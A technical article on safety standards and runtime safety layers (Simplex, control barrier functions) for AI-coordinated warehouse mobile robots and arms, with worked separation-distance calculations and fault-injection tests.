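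A table in the standard sets the performance levels for the functions it lists, so the integrator doesn't normally need the risk graph for them. According to TÜV Rheinland (2021), these levels are based on the hazards listed in an annex to the standard. Designers generally build person detection and braking to PL d. Speed monitoring needs to be equally reliable wherever the size of the scanner's protective field depends on the vehicle's speed, because a robot travelling faster than the designer assumed could detect a worker but fail to stop in time.

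ISO 3691-4 also sets requirements for the building, because the condition of the floor and the space around the vehicle affect its safety. A normative annex covers the preparation of the operating zone, the defined area where the vehicle runs. An operating hazard zone is a part of this area where people can be exposed to a hazard, such as a passage with little clearance. A restricted zone keeps out unauthorised people, and a confined zone is an enclosure meant to keep everybody out.

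A new draft, *prEN ISO 3691-4*, appeared in 2026. Its scope, as listed by the Estonian standards body EVS, has the same exclusions as the 2023 edition and does not mention AI.

The American R15.08 standards cover mobile robots from manufacture to use in the workplace. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that Part 1, for manufacturers, was reaffirmed in 2026 with no technical changes since 2020. Part 2 (2023) covers robots adapted to a particular workplace, and fleets that operate as one system. Part 3, the newest, was published by A3 (2026) on 23 April 2026 and covers safe use and managing changes to the robots or their surroundings.

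An ordinary mobile robot falls under both ISO 3691-4 and R15.08-1, so an American buyer may ask for both. An arm mounted on a mobile base is harder to classify. ISO 10218 now includes such an arm in its definition of an industrial robot, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the standard extends to the combination. But Part 2 excludes hazards from mobility when an arm is fitted to a driverless truck or mobile platform. ISO 3691-4 covers the vehicle but has no section on robot arms.

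No ISO standard therefore clearly covers the hazards that arise only from combining an arm with a vehicle. For example, the arm may reach beyond the area the vehicle's scanner protects, a heavy object at full reach may tip the vehicle, or the base may drive off while the arm is still inside a rack. Under the ISO standards, the integrator has to identify these hazards in the general risk assessment and find remedies for them. R15.08-1, by contrast, does include mobile robots with arms. Robots that must balance to stay upright need further standards.

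### What fleet-management software has to satisfy

Fleet-management software assigns jobs to mobile robots and directs their traffic. ISO 3691-4 covers this software because the standard defines a driverless truck system as the vehicles and the components that manage their automatic operation, such as traffic control. The control system may be on the vehicle or separate from it, so an AI coordinator on a distant server is part of the system the standard covers.

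The coordinator needs a performance level (PL) only if it performs a safety function. To determine this, the integrator has to ask whether something else would still protect people if the coordinator gave the worst possible command. If the scanner, safety controller and brakes would stop the robot anyway, the coordinator needs no PL.

The answer is different if people depend on the coordinator. Suppose a technician is repairing a rack and only an entry on the coordinator's map keeps robots out of the aisle. Keeping them out is then a safety function, and the coordinator, its server and its network connection would all have to meet the required level. The integrator can avoid this with a locked gate at the end of the aisle, or with a switch that acts on the robots through the safety controller.

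ISO 10218-2 adds rules for controlling an arm remotely, including when remote control may be active and how local control takes priority. If an AI coordinator sends commands to the arm, a technician who switches to local control has to be sure that the coordinator can no longer move it.

### A worked installation: limits and hazards

In a hypothetical warehouse, 40 mobile robots bring shelves to two picking arms, while 15 people on the same floor pack orders and clear faults. An AI coordinator assigns the orders, chooses each robot's route and speed, and decides which item an arm picks next. The integrator excludes it from all safety functions.

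The integrator first defines the limits of use. The robots carry up to 400 kg at up to 1.5 metres per second on a dry, level floor. Only trained adults may enter, because neither ISO 3691-4 nor ISO 10218-2 covers areas open to the public.

If robots followed fixed routes, these limits could include a map of the lanes, and the integrator could concentrate on checking those lanes. An AI coordinator may send a robot down any free aisle, so the integrator has to define the whole area where robots may travel and check the floor and clearances throughout it. The limits on load, floor condition and training would be the same without AI.

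The next step is to list the hazards. A robot could hit someone or crush them against a rack, and a hard stop could topple its shelf. An arm could hit a person who follows a robot into the arm's cell, or restart while someone is inside. ISO 10218-2 lists 22 tasks to help the integrator avoid missing a phase of work, up from ten in the 2011 edition. The additions include software integration, changes to the application and disposal.

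The coordinator makes exposure harder to estimate, although it does not change the harm a moving robot can do to a person. A packing bench that one robot passes each hour today could have one passing every minute tomorrow, after the coordinator finds a faster route. The integrator therefore assumes frequent exposure throughout the operating zone. The coordinator may also create hazards that no single robot presents, for example by sending two robots to opposite ends of an aisle with a worker between them.

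DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, offers guidance for an extended risk assessment of driverless trucks where there is crossing traffic, overtaking or a mix of vehicles. An AI-coordinated warehouse may have all three, so checking that each vehicle complies with ISO 3691-4 is only part of the assessment.

### Assigning safety functions and choosing safeguards

The integrator now assigns a safety function to each hazard that needs one. The table gives the main ones.

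| Safety function | Level | Source of the level | What the coordinator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot stops for a person in its path | PL d | Common practice, checked against ISO 3691-4 | Slow the robot earlier |
| Mobile robot stays below 1.5 m/s | PL d | Matched to person detection | Choose any lower speed |
| Mobile robot brakes on command | PL d | Common practice, checked against ISO 3691-4 | Request an ordinary stop |
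| Arm stops when someone enters its cell | PL d | Default in ISO 10218-2 | Request an ordinary stop |
| Arm stays below 250 mm/s at reduced speed | PL d | Default in ISO 10218-2 | Nothing, because a technician is in control |
| Emergency stop of the arms | PL c | Default in ISO 10218-2 | Nothing |

None of these levels depends on how good the coordinator is. Better planning may mean fewer protective stops, but the integrator can't use it as a reason to fit a less reliable scanner.

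Each mobile robot has a safety scanner at the front and another at the rear. A fence surrounds the arms, with a light curtain across the opening where robots deliver shelves. The integrator considers replacing the fence with power and force limiting but rejects this option because the arms would have to move slowly and the goods vary too much. The coordinator might direct an arm to pick up a cushion and then a metal bracket, so the contact measurements would have to cover the most hazardous item in the warehouse.

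A robot arriving through the opening would interrupt the light curtain and stop the arms. The usual solution is muting, which briefly suspends the curtain while the load passes. The integrator uses sensors wired to the safety controller to recognise the robot and trigger muting, and makes the opening too narrow for a person to walk in beside it. The coordinator has exact arrival times for each robot, so using it to trigger muting would be convenient, but it would then be part of a PL d function, and a wrong message could leave the opening unprotected with a person in it.

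A person who gets past the curtain could be inside the cell when the arms restart, so the arms stay stopped until someone presses a reset button outside the fence. ISO 13855 now requires designers to calculate where to put this button so that nobody inside can reach it. The coordinator may queue the next pick but cannot perform the reset.

### Calculating how far away is far enough

A light curtain protects people only if the arm stops before they reach it. The smallest distance that ensures this is the separation distance, S. The older formula, from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, is

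S = K·T + C

K is the person's approach speed. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the machine has stopped. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain detects it.

Suppose that the arms take 0.5 seconds to stop and that the curtain detects objects 30 millimetres wide. For fine curtains, Keyence's *Light Curtain Installation and Safety Distance (Minimum Distance)* gives C as eight times the width minus 14 millimetres, so C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. The calculation starts with a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second, which gives 1,128 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the integrator may repeat it with the walking speed of 1,600:

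S = 1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s + 128 mm = 928 mm

The curtain must be at least 928 millimetres from the nearest point the arms can reach. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time would add 160 millimetres.

The current edition of ISO 13855 uses a longer formula, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out:

S = K·T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

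D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C and is the largest of the distances a person can reach over, through or under the safeguard. Z covers measurement errors and other effects that depend on the application. In this example the distance for reaching through is still 128 millimetres, so S is still 928 millimetres if Z is zero and neither of the other two distances is larger. But if the curtain is low and people can lean over it, D<sub>DS</sub> can be as much as 1,200 millimetres, which would raise S to 2,000 millimetres.

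ISO 10218-2 cites ISO 13855:2010 by date, and under its rules a dated reference means that edition only, so an integrator could comply with the 2025 robot standard while using the superseded formula. Markus Erdorf, a consultant at the sensor maker Leuze, advises companies to apply the new edition of ISO 13855 at once because it represents the state of the art. Erdorf adds in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025) that the standard now limits the gap under a light barrier to 200 millimetres, down from 300, to stop people crawling under it. Calculating S with both formulas and using the larger result takes the integrator very little extra work.

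An overhead camera system that monitors a volume could replace the curtain, but the required distance, S, would depend heavily on how small an object the system can detect. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. If the system can detect an object 55 millimetres wide, S is 973 millimetres. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 millimetres wide, it might miss an arm, so the calculation has to allow for a fully outstretched one, and S rises to 1,450 millimetres. With a detection limit of 200 millimetres, S is only slightly larger, at 1,580 millimetres. ISO 13855 mentions systems that monitor a volume but does not specify how to position them, so DGUV had to adapt the standard's rules.

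### When the hazard moves

A mobile robot covers some of the distance itself. Suppose that it is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 metres before the brakes act. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres:

0.30 m + 1.125 m = 1.425 m

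The protective field must be at least this long before any margins are added. ISO 13855 gives the same result in another form. Its formula for moving hazards adds a term, S<sub>M</sub>, for the distance the hazard travels. If the robot is not accelerating when the person appears, S<sub>M</sub> is its speed times the total stopping time, minus half the deceleration times the square of the braking time. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, including 1.5 seconds of braking, so S<sub>M</sub> is 1.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1 × 1.5² = 1.425 metres.

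A field of this length protects someone standing still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would cover 2.72 metres while the robot stopped. If they entered the field at its far edge and kept walking, they would meet the robot less than half a second later, when it was still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. Most people who see a robot coming will stop or step aside, but someone looking at a handheld scanner may not.

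The full formula in ISO 13855 for a person whose direction is unknown therefore adds the two distances, S = K·T + D<sub>DS</sub> + S<sub>M</sub> + Z. An integrator does not always have to use it for a mobile robot because, according to ISO (2024), a distance in a type C standard takes precedence, and ISO 3691-4 does not list ISO 13855 among its normative references. The risk assessment has to establish whether people are likely to walk into the robots' path without looking. Even the full formula assumes that people walk, because ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling.

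Speed and separation monitoring applies this calculation while the machine is running. Sensors track people's positions, and the safety controller repeatedly compares the actual distance with the distance needed at the machine's current speed. If the actual distance is too short, the controller slows or stops the machine. ISO 10218-2 has a normative annex with the formulas for arms, and the new ISO 13855 includes mobile machines. The table applies the ISO 13855 formula to the mobile robot, before adding D<sub>DS</sub> and Z.

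| Robot speed | Time to stop | Distance robot travels | Distance person walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.7 s | 1.43 m | 2.72 m | 4.15 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.23 m | 1.12 m | 1.35 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.11 m | 0.80 m | 0.91 m |

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 1.5 metres per second, so it can keep working much closer to people. An AI coordinator can therefore slow robots before they reach a busy bench. The safety controller must still use the speed it measures, because the coordinator's plan may be wrong or out of date.

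### Measuring the stops

The stopping times so far are assumptions, and the integrator has to replace them with measurements. Pilz explains that when the overall response time is measured, the designer uses the highest of ten values rather than the average. For the arms, the integrator can start from the manufacturer's data. ISO 10218-1 requires this data to include stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, load and reach, unless the arm has a safety function that limits its stopping time or distance.

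The mobile robots need tests with the heaviest shelf on the smoothest part of the floor. If a fully loaded robot brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is 0.30 + 1.41 = 1.71 metres, 20 percent more than in the first calculation. Allowances for scanner error and brake wear bring the protective field to 2 metres. The safety controller switches to a shorter field when the measured speed falls, so that robots can turn in narrow aisles without stopping for every rack.

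The coordinator affects which braking cases the integrator has to measure, even though it does not change how a robot brakes. Under a fixed program, robots might always carry heavy shelves slowly, but the coordinator could combine the heaviest shelf with the highest speed and the slipperiest aisle. The integrator therefore has to test that combination or have the safety controller prevent it.

### Validating with injected faults

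Validation checks that the finished installation does what the risk assessment assumed. ISO 3691-4 includes tests of person detection, and ISO 10218-2 requires the integrator to validate the safeguards and the settings of the safety functions. An annex to ISO 10218-2 suggests a method for each requirement, such as inspection, measurement or a practical test. The annex is informative (not mandatory), so the integrator may choose another method but must still carry out the check.

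A stop that works under normal conditions may not work when a part fails, so the integrator also introduces faults on purpose. The examples below include both ordinary hardware faults and faults in the coordinator.

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Cut one of a scanner's two output wires | The robot stops and does not restart by itself |
| Disconnect one of a motor's two speed sensors | The drive detects the mismatch and stops |
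| Hold back the safety messages on the network | The watchdog stops the drives |
| Shorten the protective field in the settings | The checksum no longer matches the accepted value |
| Make the coordinator order 2.5 m/s | The robot stops when it exceeds its speed limit |
| Make the coordinator drive a robot at a test dummy | The robot stops before reaching it |
| Make the coordinator start an arm while the curtain is interrupted | The arm does not move |
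| Switch off the coordinator while all 40 robots are moving | Every protective stop still works |

The first four tests would be the same in a warehouse without AI. The others are new and test whether the safety functions work regardless of what the coordinator decides, not whether its decisions are good. The integrator cannot try every possible command and does not need to if the safety controller takes no input from the coordinator. If the coordinator can influence the controller in any way, for example by choosing which protective field is active, the integrator has to show that none of the coordinator's possible choices leaves a person unprotected.

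The integrator also tests the whole fleet at its busiest, because a test on a single robot doesn't show how 40 robots load the wireless network and block one another's scanners.

### Documents, training and handover

The integrator then writes the instruction handbook. For the arms, ISO 10218-2 requires it to list the purpose, PL or SIL, inputs, outputs, response times and settings of every safety function. If the application uses speed and separation monitoring, the handbook must also give the stopping distances and the number of people the calculation allows for. A cybersecurity section describes the protective measures installed, such as firewalls, and what the user must do to maintain them, such as installing updates.

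The integrator adds a few pages on the coordinator, recording its software version, the commands it can send, the limits that the safety controller enforces on it and what the robots do if the coordinator stops responding. These records let the warehouse operator check later whether the installation still matches the one that passed the tests, but they don't give the coordinator a safety rating.

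Training has to cover the usual subjects, including emergency stops, resets and safe cell entry. ANSI notes that R15.08-1 is primarily for workplaces where people have been trained to work with the robots. In this warehouse the coordinator can change the traffic overnight, so workers can't rely on having learned where to expect vehicles, as they could with fixed routes. The trainer therefore teaches them that a robot may appear in any marked aisle.

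The layout can support the training. In studies with test subjects, DGUV found that cautious people keep well clear of a detection zone, while others take the shortest way and accept that they will trigger it if little production would be lost. Floor markings combined with warning areas, which alert people before they reach the zone, were effective in preventing intrusions. The coordinator can further reduce the temptation to cut through the zone by keeping robots away from the routes people prefer, but the scanners still have to detect anyone who does.

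At handover, the integrator and the operator walk through the building and compare it with the limits set at the start. They check the floor, the clearances and the position of each safeguard, repeat a sample of the stopping tests with the racks full, and record the checksums of the safety settings. The operator receives the handbook, the test results and the list of remaining risks. One such risk might be a corner where the racks hide people from the scanners until the last moment, so the safety controller limits the robots to 0.3 metres per second there. The operator must then keep the installation within the original limits and, under R15.08-3, manage any change to the robots or their surroundings.

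## The case for keeping AI outside the safety functions

In the example warehouse, the integrator kept the AI coordinator out of all safety functions. Many roboticists would make this a general rule, letting an AI system plan and steer but requiring a separate, simple, certified layer that can stop the machine whatever the AI does.

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 EHS Today article for workplace safety staff, Michael Bearman argues for keeping AI out of safety functions without exception. Bearman would let AI choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but not decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. Bearman would leave that decision to a layer that follows "defined, verifiable logic" and keeps working when the navigation software misreads its surroundings or fails.

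Bearman is, according to MarketScale, chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells warehouse robots. The article gives no failure rates for AI-based safety systems, and it relies on a loose comparison between navigation errors and the answers that chatbots invent. But the argument needs only the premise that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a learned model will be wrong.

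Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid robot maker Generative Bionics, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that a machine can be clever on average without being safe in the worst case. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that roboticists have long regarded external safety layers as necessary even for high-performing controllers, because sensing is imperfect and small deviations can compound.

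### Reasons for the separation

A stop layer can be small enough to check completely. If it has ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 combinations, and a test rig can try them all. Even a tiny neural network is hard to check this way. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover steered by a network that takes only three distance readings. The network has about 10,700 adjustable numbers, and an assessor could not trace any of them to a written requirement. Neural networks' response times are also hard to predict. In a second experiment, on balancing a pendulum, the round trip to a neural controller took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, in a control cycle of 4 milliseconds.

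Separation also makes updates easier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the check does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can change that controller without verifying the check again. A warehouse operator could install a new version of the coordinator every month without recertifying the scanners. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

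The remaining reason is responsibility. After an accident, an investigator can find out whether the scanner detected the person, whether the safety controller commanded a stop and whether the drive carried it out. Each device's maker has stated what it does, and the integrator is responsible for how the devices work together. If an AI model had failed to command the stop, there might be no explanation to find, and that would not excuse the employer. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis on AI tools that flag workplace hazards, warns that an employer cannot credibly use the absence of an alert as an excuse.

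A layer this simple has a narrow scope. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a safeguard covers and how strongly it is enforced. In one of Bearman's own examples, a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. A perfect protective stop would have made no difference, because nobody had considered what the robot was carrying.

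### The Simplex design

The layer that Bearman describes is a form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted check inspects each action the main controller proposes and substitutes a trusted action when the proposal is unsafe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) sums up as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has three parts:

- The capable controller does the machine's normal work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it fully.
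- The trusted controller can do less, but engineers have verified what it does. On a warehouse robot it may only brake.
- The switching rule decides at every step which of the two controls the machine.

In the example warehouse, the coordinator is the capable controller, the drives' braking functions serve as the trusted controller, and the safety controller applies the switching rule.

The capable controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

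Nesti and colleagues tested the design on their rover, which can travel at about 3 metres per second. The neural network steered it along a 20-metre corridor while a separate program monitored distances from a laser scanner. As an obstacle came closer, the program capped the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. If the obstacle entered the innermost zone, the program stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program issued the stop command within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the program slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't establish a failure rate.

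A trusted controller can keep a machine moving safely as well as stop it, which is necessary when the machine cannot safely stop where it is. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) designed such a controller for a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. A learned controller follows the planned path, and a conventional path-following program takes over before the robot can stray more than a metre from it.

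### Switching in time

The switching rule must act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. The rule must therefore test whether the machine is in a recoverable state, one from which the trusted controller can keep it safe from then on.

Consider a mobile robot driving straight towards a person who is standing still. Let *v* be its speed, and let *d* be the distance to the closest point that the robot may reach. If the robot can brake at a rate *b*, its state is recoverable when

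d ≥ v² ÷ 2b

At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, *d* must be at least 0.5 metres. (The reaction time that separation-distance formulas include would add to this.) However, the controller checks only at intervals, so it has to ask whether the state will still be recoverable at the next check. If the AI orders an acceleration *u* and the interval is Δt, the condition becomes

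d − vΔt − ½uΔt² ≥ (v + uΔt)² ÷ 2b

Suppose the controller checks every 0.1 seconds. If the AI orders the robot to hold its speed, the robot will be 0.10 metres closer at the next check and will still need 0.50 metres to stop, so the controller accepts the order only if *d* is at least 0.60 metres. If the AI orders an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot will be 0.105 metres closer and will need 0.605 metres to stop, so *d* must be at least 0.71 metres.

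Jäger and colleagues use this kind of one-step prediction. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a simpler rule, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change in one time step. In the example, this rule would apply the 0.71 metres whatever the AI ordered. The simpler rule is easier to verify but intervenes earlier.

A second rule must set when the AI gets control back. If control returns the moment the state is recoverable, the machine may switch rapidly between its two controllers, which can itself make the machine unstable. Jäger and colleagues impose a minimum waiting time. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

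None of this protects anyone if the check fails to run. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the switching rule run in every control cycle, and the paper notes that an operating system crash could stop them. *S3A* puts both on a separate chip. Nesti and colleagues kept everything on one chip and used a hypervisor to isolate the check from the neural network, but on the rover both sides ran Ubuntu Linux. Their experiment therefore supports the logic of Simplex but does not show whether their implementation could earn a performance level.

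### Control barrier functions

A Simplex robot drives normally until the last safe moment and then brakes hard, whereas a control barrier function allows smaller and earlier corrections. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

The designer chooses a quantity h(x), calculated from the machine's state *x*, such as its position and speed. The quantity is zero or positive while the machine is safe and negative when it is not. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

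dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *h* starts at or above zero, it therefore stays there, provided the machine behaves as the designer's equations predict.

Many commands may satisfy the inequality, so the filter picks the one closest to the AI's command. It minimises (*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>)², where *u*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's command and *u* is the command the filter sends. If the AI's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

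For the robot approaching a person, a suitable choice is the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v² ÷ 2b

While the person stands still, *d* falls at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −v − vu ÷ b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives

u ≤ b(γh ÷ v − 1)

The table shows what this permits at 1 m/s, with *b* = 1 m/s² and γ = 1 s⁻¹.

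| Distance left, d | h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter sends if the AI orders a constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | Constant speed |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0 | Constant speed |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m/s² | Braking at 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² | Full braking |

A robot that reaches 1.5 metres begins to slow gently, so it never arrives at the last row at full speed. It approaches the closest permitted point slowly. If the AI had already commanded harder braking than the filter requires, the filter would leave the command unchanged.

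The constant γ sets how early the filter acts. With γ at 4 per second, the robot may hold its speed until it has only 0.75 metres left, and then has to brake more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of transparent tuning among industry's needs, along with certified limits and predictable computing time. The paper also offers a learned approximation that speeds up the calculation, but its guarantee applies only to the exact version. Using the approximation as the safety function would put a learned model back inside it.

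In the example, full braking always satisfies the inequality as long as *h* is not negative. But a real robot may face several limits at once. If it must brake gently to keep its shelf from toppling, there may be no command that both protects the person and keeps the shelf upright. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for finding such conflicts in advance, for systems with simple linear behaviour. The filter also needs accurate figures for the machine. If it assumes stronger braking than the loaded robot can manage, it could let the robot overrun.

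Researchers disagree about which design behaves more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid back-and-forth switching with Simplex and recommend barrier filters as a remedy, though these need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes the same fault to safety filters and favours Simplex for computers with limited resources. Safety controllers generally have modest processors, which is a reason to use Simplex.

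### ISO 10218 limits inside a filter

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, June 2026) applied the method to speed and separation monitoring of a robot arm. Conventional monitoring assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm at a constant speed, here 1.6 metres per second. With the paper's values for reaction time, braking and minimum gap, the arm could approach at 1 metre per second only if the person was at least 1.48 metres away, and had to stop at 0.49 metres.

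Parma and colleagues replace the assumption with measurement. Their filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, then subtracts the minimum allowed gap of 0.25 metres to get *h*. It recalculates *h* 500 times a second for pairs of points on the person and the arm.

They tested two versions on a UR10e arm hung from the ceiling, with a camera that tracks 18 points on the body and a radar-camera sensor that double-checks the person's position. One version may leave the programmed path to avoid the person, while the other must stay near it and mainly adjusts the arm's speed along it. They compared both versions with a conventional speed limit in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours), using the same recorded human movements for all three.

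| | Conventional speed limit | Filter free to leave the path | Filter held near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Programmed points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Average progress relative to the programmed speed | 15% | not applicable | 81% |
| Mean deviation from the path | none by design | 38 mm | 14 mm |

The filter that could leave the path completed more laps than the one held near it, but skipped more than a third of the path's points. The points it reached were equivalent to about 625 full laps, compared with 733 for the other filter.

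In tests on the real arm, however, *h* fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards it. Sometimes the arm was already backing away, but at other times it was still moving towards the person while it braked. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that this is potentially hazardous and suggest a larger minimum gap. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only while the arm can accelerate as fast as the filter requires.

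The filter was a Python program running on an uncertified desktop Intel processor, with ROS 2 and Ubuntu Linux connecting the parts. In 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, it found no answer within its 2-millisecond limit and repeated the previous command. One repeated command is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an assessor would want proof that many cannot occur in a row. The experiment followed the distance rule in ISO 10218 but did not meet the standard's reliability requirements for safety functions.

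### Needless stops and the temptation to weaken the check

The 41 laps illustrate the main objection to a simple stop layer. A check with little information about what a person is doing has to be set for the worst case, so it often stops a robot that would not have hit anyone. These unnecessary stops can tempt people to weaken the check, and then the certified layer no longer protects anyone. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026), a talk on an AI-based mobile robot with a yes-or-no proximity check, lists being unable to move as a hazard. Suppliers feel this pressure too. *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, written from a vendor's point of view in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, says safety must never detract from performance.

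Aviation provides good evidence that people are tempted to switch off a safety system that intervenes unnecessarily. In a study during the development of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up only when they felt they had to, and used the results to keep the system from acting before an alert pilot would.

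Designers, like operators, can be tempted to restrict a safety function to avoid false stops. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by arguing that the neural network cannot command more than 1 metre per second. The safety check therefore depends on the component it is supposed to guard against, and their own simulated attack raised that limit to 2 metres per second.

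Defenders of separation can reply that a warehouse robot differs from a fighter jet. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person but may reopen needlessly fairly often. A mobile robot is more like the lift, because a needless stop usually wastes only seconds. How the robot restarts matters more than the stop itself. If each of the 40 robots in the example warehouse makes one needless stop an hour, and somebody has to walk over and spend two minutes resetting it, the stops take up 80 minutes of staff time every hour, more than one full-time job. If the robots resume by themselves and lose ten seconds each time, the fleet loses about 0.3 percent of its working time.

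The stop layer can also slow a robot in stages. The robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering* must slow to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The AI can plan so that robots trigger fewer stops, as in the example warehouse. In Nesti and colleagues' ordinary test run, the network reached the end of the corridor without triggering a stop.

The 19-fold gap between 41 and 789 laps comes from one simulated task and one set of recorded movements, so it is a poor guide to what a typical installation loses. An arm that people seldom approach would lose far less. But where people and arms work close together, better planning can recover only part of the loss. If Parma and colleagues' filter ran above a certified stop still set for a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the stop would halt the arm at the same distances as before. For the arm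 to work closer to people, the certified layer itself would have to use the person's measured movements. The body tracking would then be part of a PL d safety function, and such tracking normally relies on a learned model.

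## The case for certifying AI inside the safety functions

A laser scanner detects that something is in its protective field, but not what it is. A robot that relies on one stops for a pallet left in the aisle just as it stops for a worker, and a fast arm often has to stay behind a fence. Engineers who want AI inside the safety functions argue that these limits reduce safety as well as output.

In the example warehouse, the light curtain at the arms' cell cannot distinguish a robot from a person, so the safety controller has to mute it for every delivery. A camera system that recognises people could monitor the opening continuously and stop the arms only for a person. It could also detect a worker leaning into a robot's path above the scanner's beam. If it could distinguish hands from heads, an arm could touch a hand lightly but keep well away from a head. The system could also estimate from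 posture and direction of movement whether someone is about to step out, and slow the robot before anything enters the scanner's field.

PFH does not capture all of this benefit. A scanner whose beam passes under the leaning worker has not failed, so the injury does not count toward its PFH. A learned detector could have a higher failure rate and still prevent more injuries because it covers more of the space.

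A company can gain the extra protection by keeping the scanner and adding a camera that can only request more stops. If the camera misses someone, the scanner still works as before, so the camera needs no performance level. But the robot still stops for every pallet. Only a detector that can mute or replace the scanner removes those stops, and people's safety then depends on that detector. The dispute about certification is mostly about detectors of this kind.

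### Who is making the case

Some of the support comes from research at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute. Its *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other things and is meant to surpass light barriers. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, argues that light barriers, cages and low speeds protect workers but restrict shared workspaces too much. The institute also belongs to the working group that is writing the next international document on AI in safety functions.

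NVIDIA has more to gain, since it sells the computers that run such detectors. It maintains that traditional safety methods cannot work once robots work outside cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". It says it also chairs the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and for the new AI document. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, so a chair can't set the rules alone, but a supplier with a product to certify can use that position to influence them.

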